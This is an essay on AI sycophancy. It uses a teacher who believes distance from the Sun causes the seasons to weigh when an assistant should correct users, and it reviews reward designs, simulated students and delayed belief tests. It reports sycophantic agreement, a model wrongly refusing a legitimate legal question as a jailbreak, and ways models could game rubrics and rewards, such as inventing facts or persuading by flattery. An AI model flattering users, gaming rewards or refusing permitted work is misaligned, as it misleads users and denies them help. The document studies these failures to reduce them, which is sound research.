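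A pupil may write that summer begins on 1 June, as their teacher said, when the assistant has been using the solstice, around 21 June. Meteorologists use the earlier date and astronomers the later one, so the pupil's claim isn't false and the assistant should adopt the class's convention. The assistant shouldn't defer in the same way if the pupil's notes say that the Earth's distance from the Sun causes the seasons, because no convention makes that true.

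The notes are still some evidence. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the assistant puts the odds that the tilt explanation is right at 99 to 1, and that the notes are right nine times out of ten. The notes lower those odds to 99 to 9, or a probability of about 92 per cent. For something as well established as the cause of the seasons, the starting odds should be far higher. The assistant could reasonably ask to see the passage, since the pupil may have copied it wrongly, but it has no reason to withdraw the explanation.

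**A recent event.** The teacher wants to open the lesson with last week's heatwave, which broke the national temperature record. The assistant's training data ended months ago and contains a lower record. That figure is good evidence of what the record used to be, but it gives the assistant no reason to deny that the heatwave broke it. The assistant should look the event up or say that its information may be out of date.

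*Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* faced the same problem, because it studied events that happened after the models' training. The models received facts to work from and, in a later experiment, could also search the web to verify facts. Without such help, a model can mistake its own ignorance for a user's error. When a user asked about an article of a Chinese law on veterans, one model that Murray and colleagues tested called it "a fabricated jailbreak attempt", meaning a trick to get round its safeguards.

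The teacher says that eight-year-olds are too young to learn about the Earth's orbit. Bhattacharjee and colleagues score replies to contested claims like this one by whether they present the different views fairly, and expect a respectful correction only when a claim is false. One message can contain both kinds of claim. If the teacher adds that young children should therefore learn the distance theory first because it's "basically right", the assistant can discuss the age question as a matter of judgment and still say that the distance theory is wrong, since a theory isn't contested just because many people believe it.

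**An incidental error.** The teacher asks the assistant to fix the commas in the school's summer fair invitation, which mentions "these weeks when we are closest to the Sun". The error hardly affects the task, so the second premise is weak. But parents and pupils will read the invitation, and a one-line note after the corrected text would take very little of the teacher's time. A paragraph on orbital mechanics would be too much. If the sentence belonged to a character in a short story, the assistant could leave it alone.

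Frequent corrections also cause problems when the assistant is wrong. Opening replies with "Wait a minute" made models object to some true statements as well as false ones. A user who keeps having to defend correct claims may stop reading the assistant's objections.

**A distressed user.** Pulipaka and colleagues describe someone whose friends have just humiliated them for believing that the Earth is flat. Agreeing would be sycophantic, and a physics lecture that ignored the humiliation would be cold. A good reply would acknowledge that the experience was painful and say plainly that the Earth is round. The premises don't determine how soon to say it. If someone in mourning mentions the distance theory in passing, the assistant can let it go because it has no bearing on what they need. If they ask whether it is true, they should get an honest answer.

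Telling a model to be accurate can make it less sycophantic but colder. An instruction to put accuracy first cut Gemini 3.8 Flash's sycophantic failures from 64.4 to 7.4 per cent, but raised its failures to respond properly to what users had shared about themselves from 5.5 to 41.8 per cent. A longer instruction that asked for both firmness and warmth reduced sycophantic failures to 24.9 per cent without making the model colder. The researchers had tuned that instruction by hand to suit their own scoring rules, so it might do less well elsewhere.

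### Objections to firm correction

A tutor that contradicts the course can harm a student even when it is right. The student may not know whom to believe, and could lose marks on the teacher's exam for an answer the teacher doesn't expect. Kasneci and Kasneci accept that a tutor can appropriately defer to a teacher's notation, framing and conventions. They call a reply sycophantic only if the student presses for agreement and the tutor then endorses or substantially blurs a misconception that it should have corrected at the level of the course.

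This answers most of the objection, since a tutor can use the course's simplified diagrams and vocabulary without teaching anything false. It does not cover cases where the mark scheme is wrong. The assistant can then tell the pupil what causes the seasons, say that the notes give a different answer, and suggest asking the teacher. That way the pupil knows about the conflict before the exam and can decide what to write.

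The other objection is that criticism can make people try less hard. Kasneci and Kasneci cite a 1996 review by Avraham Kluger and Angelo DeNisi, who found that feedback improved performance on average but lowered it in more than a third of cases. An accurate correction doesn't help a pupil if its bluntness makes them give up on science. Some of the face-saving replies that EDUFRAMETRAP counts as failures might therefore be sensible compromises.

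The review measured how well people performed, not whether their misconceptions survived, so it supports taking care over how an assistant corrects people much more than it supports leaving them with a false belief. Kluger and DeNisi also argued that feedback becomes less effective as it draws attention to the person and away from the task. An assistant can therefore talk about the seasons rather than the pupil's ability. If a pupil is halfway through working out why Australia has summer in December, it may also be better to let them finish and find the contradiction themselves. Waiting becomes sycophancy if the assistant meanwhile tells the pupil that the distance theory is right.

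### Giving reasons without manipulating

The third premise, that correction respects the user, depends on how the assistant corrects them. An assistant could tell the teacher that only careless teachers still believe the distance theory, or hint that parents will complain. Either might change the teacher's mind without giving them any reason to think that the tilt causes the seasons.

A useful way to test a method of persuasion is to ask whether it would work just as well for the false belief. Flattery and fear could persuade someone that the seasons are caused by the Earth's distance from the Sun as easily as they could persuade them of the correct explanation, the Earth's tilt. The fact that the Earth is nearest the Sun in January would not work equally well for both, provided the teacher can check it. Reasons also have to be true and fairly chosen, since models can argue effectively for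 conspiracy theories when they are free to lie, and a one-sided list of true examples can also mislead. An assistant can still be kind under this test, as long as it doesn't use kindness in place of evidence.

In *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, the researchers told the model to prioritise persuasion, value accuracy and empathy, and avoid coercion. A ban on coercion does not obviously rule out flattery or selective use of facts. The accuracy requirement protects the user more, but it would be safer to tell the model to explain the evidence without trying to persuade.

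A little manipulation is probably unnecessary, even to spare thirty pupils a false lesson, since facts alone were enough in the *Just the facts* experiment. A teacher who changed their mind because of flattery would also have no answer if a pupil asked why the tilt matters.

Respecting the user also means accepting that they may not be convinced. Pulipaka and colleagues draw on the philosopher Gerald Dworkin, who described paternalism as interfering with a person's choices for their own good. Refusing all further help until the teacher agrees would interfere with the teacher's choices, but stating a fact doesn't. If the teacher has read the explanation and still wants a lesson on the distance theory, the assistant doesn't have to keep arguing. But the lesson also affects the pupils, who aren't there to object. The assistant can decline to present the theory as fact and offer a lesson in which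 the pupils test it, starting with the weather in Sydney at Christmas.

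## Training targets that reward lasting correction

Preference training relies on immediate ratings, which are a poor guide to how a teacher who believes the distance theory of the seasons will answer a pupil's question about summer two months later. Other training targets are closer to that outcome, but most are harder to measure, and a model can learn to score well on any of them without helping the teacher.

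### A score for what the user believes later

Let *p*₀ be the probability that a user gives to a claim before the conversation, and *p*₁ the probability that they give to it some weeks later, without help. Let *t* be 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. The squared error of a belief is (*p* − *t*)², and a reply's score is the fall in that error:

S = (p₀ − t)² − (p₁ − t)²

Preference training optimises for the highest expected rating, while the aim here is the highest expected S. The same replies do best on both measures only if people give higher ratings to replies that will leave them better informed.

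Suppose the teacher is 80 per cent sure of the distance theory. The theory is false, so the squared error is 0.8², or 0.64. The table gives invented results for four replies.

| Reply | Rating out of 5 | Belief at once | Belief after two months | Score at once | Score after two months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agrees | 4.6 | 85% | 85% | −0.08 | −0.08 |
| Hedges | 4.3 | 70% | 75% | 0.15 | 0.08 |
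| Refutes | 3.9 | 20% | 45% | 0.60 | 0.44 |
| Refutes, then sets a problem | 3.5 | 25% | 35% | 0.58 | 0.52 |

Training an assistant on user ratings would favour agreement. Rewarding it for what people believe straight after a correction would favour a plain refutation, while rewarding it for what they believe two months later would favour a refutation that also makes the teacher work something out, such as why Australia has summer in December.

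Squaring the error reveals entrenched misconceptions that an average belief would hide. Suppose that two months after a refutation, half the users have dropped the distance theory completely and the other half are 90 per cent sure of it. Their average belief is 45 per cent, but their average squared error is 0.41, compared with 0.20 if every user were 45 per cent sure. The score also penalises mistaken corrections. If a user is rightly 80 per cent sure that the tilt causes the seasons and the assistant talks them down to 50, the squared error rises from 0.04 to 0.25.

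Some of the questions should ask users to predict what will happen in a new case, as in any test of lasting correction. Beliefs also drift without correction, so a developer would need to compare users randomly assigned to different replies.

### Separating the truth from the user's opinion

The simplest remedy is to change the training examples. A developer takes claims whose truth is known, adds user opinions that are right as often as they are wrong, and trains the model to give the correct answer every time. In examples about the cause of the seasons, "I think it's the distance" and "I think it's the tilt" appear equally often and are followed by the same answer, so the model can't use the user's opinion to predict the answer.

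Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy (2026), in *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning*, compared this approach, which Jerry Wei and colleagues introduced in 2023, with a reward that needs no correct answers. They used a common training method called GRPO, in which the model writes several replies to the same prompt and training makes the replies that score above the group's average more likely. Each reply answered a true-or-false question and predicted how the rest of the group would answer. The reward, called the Bayesian Truth Serum, favours answers that are more common than the group predicted:

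information score = ln(actual share giving the answer / predicted share)

For example, suppose a user insists on the distance theory and the model writes ten replies. In six it calls the theory false, though with every reply it predicted that only 40 per cent would do so. Those six each score ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41, and the four that accept the theory each score −0.41. A second term rewards accurate predictions, and without it the method did not reduce sycophancy.

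After this training, the share of answers that the model changed under pressure fell from 23 to 4 per cent, and its accuracy under pressure rose from 80 to 93 per cent. Training on synthetic data with known answers did about as well and used much less computing power. This older method therefore looks like the better choice for a topic like the seasons, where the answer is known.

Mytsyk and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, applying a symmetric rule agreed in advance to all the replies cannot raise their information score. But the reward depends on what the model has already learned, so a model that has learned the distance theory could become more consistent in teaching it. Synthetic data avoids this problem if its answers are right, but it can teach too narrow or too broad a lesson, as when Tülu 3 learned to deny true claims about inventors. Both methods train the model to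 answer correctly, but neither rewards an explanation that a user will understand or remember.

### Penalising agreement

A developer can also keep the ordinary reward and subtract something when the model endorses a false belief. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia work out the smallest penalty that stops preference training from increasing agreement. With *w* again the weight of the penalty for drifting, and M₁ and M₀ the averages of e^(r/w) over agreeing and correcting replies, the agreement penalty is

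λ = w ln(M₁ / M₀)

or zero if that is negative. In the earlier invented case, where 55 per cent of raters preferred agreement, λ equals the lead of 0.20 that agreeing replies had in reward. Subtracting it cancels the lead, and the model goes on agreeing 20 per cent of the time instead of rising to 65.

Of all the ways to prevent the increase, this one changes the trained model least, so it should preserve most of what the model learned from ratings. But it does not reduce the sycophancy the model started with, which is a serious limitation if models are already sycophantic before preference training. A larger penalty could reduce that initial sycophancy, but it would change the model more.

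The penalty also requires a detector that recognises agreement, and the developer has to know which users are wrong. A detector might catch "you're right, it's the distance" but miss a lesson plan that has pupils call out "summer" at the point of the orbit nearest the Sun. Training would then favour replies like the lesson plan. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia warn that optimisation may exploit such errors, and they did not train a model with the penalty. They cite work by Papadatos and Freedman in which subtracting a measure of agreement from a reward model's scores made the replies it selected less sycophantic.

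*Pressure, What Pressure?* (2026) splits the reward into separate scores for resisting pressure, following the evidence supplied and keeping a consistent position, with a penalty for flattery and hedging. The training prompts combine three levels of pressure with evidence for either side. A model that never changed its answer would score lower whenever the evidence favoured the other side, so the design should discourage stubbornness as well as giving in to pressure. But a penalty on hedging could discourage a model from admitting real uncertainty.

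The paper also points out that GRPO can't steer a model away from sycophancy when every reply in a group is sycophantic, because the replies all score about the same. This could easily happen with the teacher's lesson request, since a model that always accepts the distance theory in response never produces a correction to reward. The developer would first have to show the model some examples of corrections.

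### Scoring the parts of a refutation

Research on refutation texts suggests a more specific target. A human or model judge could check each reply for the parts that a good refutation needs. The table gives such a rubric for replies about what causes the seasons, along with ways a model could score well without doing what the rubric is meant to reward.

| Part | What the judge looks for | How a model could game it |
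|---|---|---|
| The misconception | The reply states the distance theory | Attributing it to users who don't believe it |
| The refutation | The reply says plainly that the theory is false | Calling it "partly right" later in the reply |
| The evidence | The reply gives a fact that conflicts with the theory | Making up an impressive fact |
| The explanation | The reply explains the angle of sunlight and the length of days | Mentioning the tilt without saying why it matters |

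*To Align Long, Plan Short* (2026) cites research in other settings where breaking a judgment into weighted criteria improved both the reward and the model trained on it. The paper also cites evidence that a reward does most harm when it is wrong about the replies it scores highest. Sometimes marking down a decent refutation would therefore probably do less damage than giving full marks to a fluent but false explanation, because training pushes the model towards whatever gets full marks. Judges also become much less accurate as conversations get longer, which is a problem if the user objects several times.

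The wording of a rubric also matters. In the experiment by Bhattacharjee and colleagues, the rubric for supportiveness marked down replies that challenged the user's position, and inappropriate agreement rose by 6.0 percentage points, one of the largest increases. The average gap across their 20 values was only 0.3 points after 10 training steps and 1.1 after 250, and reached its full size after 1,000, so a brief trial might have missed the problem.

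A better rubric would reward kindness and correction separately. Kasneci and Kasneci call a tutor "kind-but-correct" when it stays supportive without giving up the correction. But their automatic judges often disagreed about which replies met that standard, so people would need to check such judges regularly.

None of these studies trained a model on a refutation rubric and then tested users. The case for trying it rests on two separate findings, that refutation texts help readers and that models learn to produce what rubrics reward. The rubric would also score only the text, so a reply could contain every required part and still fail because the teacher skipped the paragraph.

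### Ratings given after the consequences

People might give more useful ratings if they could see how the advice turned out. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, call this hindsight feedback. They studied shopping advice, where a chatbot can please a customer by saying that a television has a feature it lacks. An immediate rating depends on what the customer expects to happen, and the chatbot's claims shape that expectation. The researchers therefore had a language model simulate the purchase and its outcome, and only then collected a simulated judgment of which conversation was better.

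Under this arrangement, the chatbot has less to gain from overselling because the simulated outcome depends on what the customer bought, not on what the chatbot said about it. The researchers trained one version of Llama-3-8B on immediate feedback and another on hindsight feedback, then tested both with 200 people. Participants rated the service before and after learning whether their purchase met their requirements. Utility was −1 for an unsuitable purchase, 0 for buying nothing and up to 1 for a suitable purchase at the lowest price.

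| Measure | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on hindsight feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before learning the outcome (out of 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome (out of 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Buyers who regretted the purchase | 64% | 23% |

A developer who saw only the first row would have had no reason to choose the better chatbot. This is strong evidence that immediate ratings can hide harm, at least in a simple setting where the chatbot knows the facts and the customer doesn't. On a separate sycophancy test, the hindsight version also did a little better than the original model, while the version trained on immediate feedback did a little worse.

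Nobody in this experiment had a misconception to give up. Buyers soon discover a bad purchase, but a teacher can explain the seasons by the Earth's distance from the Sun for twenty years without any obvious consequence. A developer would have to simulate a consequence, such as a pupil with cousins in Sydney asking why they spend Christmas on the beach, or show raters the date when the Earth is nearest the Sun before they choose between two replies.

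That second option requires few resources, and it would deal with raters who choose the wrong reply because they share the teacher's misconception. But a rater who knows the answer may judge a refutation excellent without knowing whether the teacher would remember it. A model could also do well on hindsight ratings by making mistakes whose consequences don't appear in the simulation.

### Simulated students

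A simulated student seems to offer what the other targets lack, a learner who can be tested after the lesson. A developer can run thousands of lessons in a day and reward the tutor when the student improves. *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?* (Adak, Hazra and colleagues, 2026) describes several systems of this kind. One rewards a tutor partly for the predicted chance that the student's next answer will be right. In another, stronger pressure to get problems solved quickly made the tutor more likely to give away the solutions. A tutor explaining the seasons could similarly say "the answer is tilt" and be rewarded when the student repeats it.

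In *StudentSim*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained simulated students on real students' records in chess, mathematics and English writing. The simulated chess players chose the same move as the person they imitated 51 per cent of the time, compared with 23 per cent for GPT-5.4 when prompted to imitate the same people. The researchers then trained chess tutors with different rewards, and eight competitive players rated the results.

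| Chess tutor | Replies without misleading errors | Quality of guidance (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 75.7% | 2.99 |
| Rewarded through a prompted GPT-5.4 student | 71.6% | 3.08 |
| Rewarded through the trained student | 90.5% | 3.31 |

Training a tutor with a language model that merely played a student made the tutor slightly less accurate than it was without that training. The third tutor's success is harder to interpret because its reward also included a penalty for misdescribing the board and a score for teaching style. The second tutor's reward included neither, so the penalty may explain much of the gain in accuracy.

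Yang, Wang and colleagues judge a simulated student's response to guidance by how often it reaches the correct answer, which their simulated chess students did 91 per cent of the time. They do not compare this with how often the real players would have understood the same advice. A simulated student that almost always learns may make poor explanations look effective. The simulation also covers only one response to guidance, and the researchers leave forgetting to future work, so it does not test whether a correction lasts.

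The memory benchmark MIST shows the difficulty in an extreme form. In *Recalling Too Well*, Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues (2026) had language models play users with scientific misconceptions. The default user is told to persist in the misconception. Another type of user is told to resist the first correction and then, by the third or fourth message, to admit the mistake and state the correct view, which the prompt supplies.

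These scripts suit the benchmark's purpose of producing different conversations for memory systems to store, but they would be useless for measuring teaching. If the agreeable user played the teacher, it would give up the distance theory after a clear explanation of the tilt, but also after an assistant had simply said "wrong" three times. Both replies would get the same score, so training could not favour the better one. The persistent user has the opposite fault, because no explanation is supposed to change its mind.

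Few simulated learners are scripted so openly, but any language model asked to play a confused teacher can already explain what causes the seasons. Adak and colleagues list fake confusion, leaked knowledge, and judges that share the simulator's biases among the hazards of simulation. A convincing simulated learner would sometimes reject the correction, decide that the tilt brings London nearer the Sun, or forget the explanation months later. Developers could check whether it does these things as often as real people do by comparing it with the conversations and follow-up surveys from experiments on AI dialogue. Until someone makes that comparison for misconceptions, simulated learning gains are mainly useful for finding replies worth testing on people.

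### Testing real users later

The most direct target is the score described at the start of this section, measured in real users. Research on AI tutors seldom measures lasting learning. Adak and colleagues examined 88 studies and recorded the strongest claim about learners that each could support. In 76, the evidence supported a claim about the quality of the teaching or something stronger. Ten measured human learning, and only one measured delayed retention or transfer to new material. Many of the others did not set out to show learning, so they should not be counted as failures, but they provide little evidence about lasting effects.

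A trial in Taipei shows that it is possible to test large numbers of students later, without AI help. *Effective Personalized AI Tutors via LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (Chung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports on a five-month Python course in ten high schools. All the students had the same chatbot. Half worked through a fixed sequence of problems. For the other half, an algorithm used their attempts and chatbot conversations to estimate what they had learned and choose the difficulty of each problem. The second group scored 0.15 standard deviations higher on a written exam without AI. The analysis covered 770 of the 1,047 participants, and those excluded included students who dropped out or were flagged for cheating.

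The exam measured whether a system guided by quicker signals had improved the outcome that mattered, but it was not used to train the algorithm. This kind of check may be the most practical use for delayed tests. The course taught new skills rather than targeting misconceptions, so the result provides little evidence about whether corrections of the distance theory would last.

Using delayed tests as the training signal itself would be slow and noisy. Suppose a developer wants to detect a difference of 0.05 in the average belief score between two versions of an assistant, and individual scores have a standard deviation of 0.3. By a standard calculation, the developer needs about 565 people per version, or about 1,400 if only 40 per cent of users answer the follow-up. That is feasible for choosing between two finished models, but training requires comparing far more replies. The developer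 could train a reward model to predict later beliefs from conversations, though optimising against it would also reinforce replies that it wrongly scores highly.

Delayed tests can be gamed as well:

- **Reminders.** If the assistant repeats the answer just before the test, the user will do well without having kept the correction for long.
- **Missing users.** People whom the assistant annoyed may not answer the follow-up, which would make a blunt version look better than it is.
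- **Easy targets.** An assistant could raise its average by correcting only the errors that people give up readily.
- **Inflated starting beliefs.** If the first measurement comes during the conversation, the assistant could strengthen the misconception before correcting it.

Most of these problems have ordinary remedies. The developer can record beliefs before the conversation, assign users at random, include those who ignored the correction, and report how many people never replied. The experiments on AI dialogue already did much of this, but they used the later results to evaluate conversations, not to train the model.

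### The risks of rewarding a change of mind

A score based only on the user's final belief rewards flattery, fear or wearing the user down as much as explanation. Training would favour whichever method worked best, including methods the developer had not thought of.

One safeguard is to reward a change of belief only if the reply also passes checks on honesty and method. Yang, Wang and colleagues similarly multiplied their chess tutor's reward by its scores for describing the board accurately and teaching in the right style. Multiplying the scores makes it much harder for a large improvement in play to make up for a false description than adding them would. An assistant that persuaded the teacher with an invented statistic could get no reward, however firmly the teacher believed in the tilt afterwards.

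Errors in the answer key are also dangerous, because the score rewards the model for spreading them. Suppose the key wrongly marks a false claim as true, and the assistant raises a user's belief in it from 20 to 70 per cent. The squared error measured against the key falls from 0.64 to 0.09, so the developer records a gain of 0.55, even though the user's real error has risen from 0.04 to 0.49.

Such mistakes are likely when language models write the training material. In 19 of MIST's 200 medical questions, the option the model had chosen as the misconception was the correct answer. Bensal and colleagues left those items out of their sycophancy rate, but training on them would have rewarded an assistant for talking people out of correct beliefs. It would be safer to reward belief change only on settled questions that experts have checked, such as the cause of the seasons, and to leave out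 contested questions and recent events.

Delayed tests also require a company to record what each user believed and contact them weeks later. A record that someone was wrong about the seasons is harmless, but one about vaccines, religion or an election could harm the user if it leaked. Users should be able to refuse to take part, and the company could delete the record after the follow-up.

Storing a user's beliefs can also make an assistant more sycophantic. Bensal and colleagues compared models given a full earlier conversation with models given only a memory system's short notes on it. On moral questions, GPT-5.2 switched from a right answer to the user's wrong one 5.7 per cent of the time with the full conversation, and 41.2 per cent with notes from a system called Mem0. On science questions, the rates were 1.1 and 3.5 per cent. The notes tended to include what the user had said and omit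 the assistant's correction. Replacing them with summaries of what both the user and the assistant had said cut the rate on moral questions to 12.8 per cent.

User profiles can have a similar effect. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues placed a one-paragraph description of the user just before a message designed to invite agreement, inappropriate agreement rose in all 14 models, by 7.0 percentage points on average. The increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A note that the teacher "believes distance causes the seasons" could therefore undo the correction in the next conversation. A developer who needs such a record for a delayed test should keep it where the assistant can't read it.

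### What developers ask of their models

OpenAI and Anthropic both publish documents that describe how their assistants should behave. In its first Model Spec, from May 2024, OpenAI told the assistant to inform people without trying to change their minds. In one example, a user says the Earth is flat. The assistant gives the scientific consensus, and when the user insists, it replies that it isn't there to persuade them. OpenAI expected this principle to be controversial and asked for views on whether an assistant has a responsibility to point people towards the truth.

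The 2025 versions are firmer about facts. Under them, the assistant should not be sycophantic or change its factual answers to suit a question's phrasing. It should also mention, briefly and respectfully, when a conversation seems to conflict with the user's longer-term goals. That would cover the teacher, who wants a lesson plan now but presumably also wants the class to learn what causes the seasons. The assistant must not steer users through manipulation or selective emphasis.

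Under Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, Claude should volunteer relevant information by default, unless other considerations outweigh this. Claude may influence beliefs by legitimate means such as evidence and sound argument, but not by manipulation. It should also avoid flattery and avoid encouraging a reliance on itself that people would not endorse on reflection. This gives the assistant more room to argue for the tilt than OpenAI's flat-Earth example does, provided it argues honestly.

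Both companies describe how the assistant should act, but neither makes the user's later belief a goal. If an assistant clearly explains the tilt to a teacher who later forgets it, the assistant has still followed the documents. This limit is sensible because a model with a duty to change minds would have a reason to keep pressing people who had heard enough. Developers can still use delayed tests to find out which honest explanations people remember.

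A written specification also doesn't determine what training rewards. The February 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec already banned sycophancy. Two months later, the company released a GPT-4o update that it had trained partly on users' thumbs-up ratings, and it had to withdraw the update.
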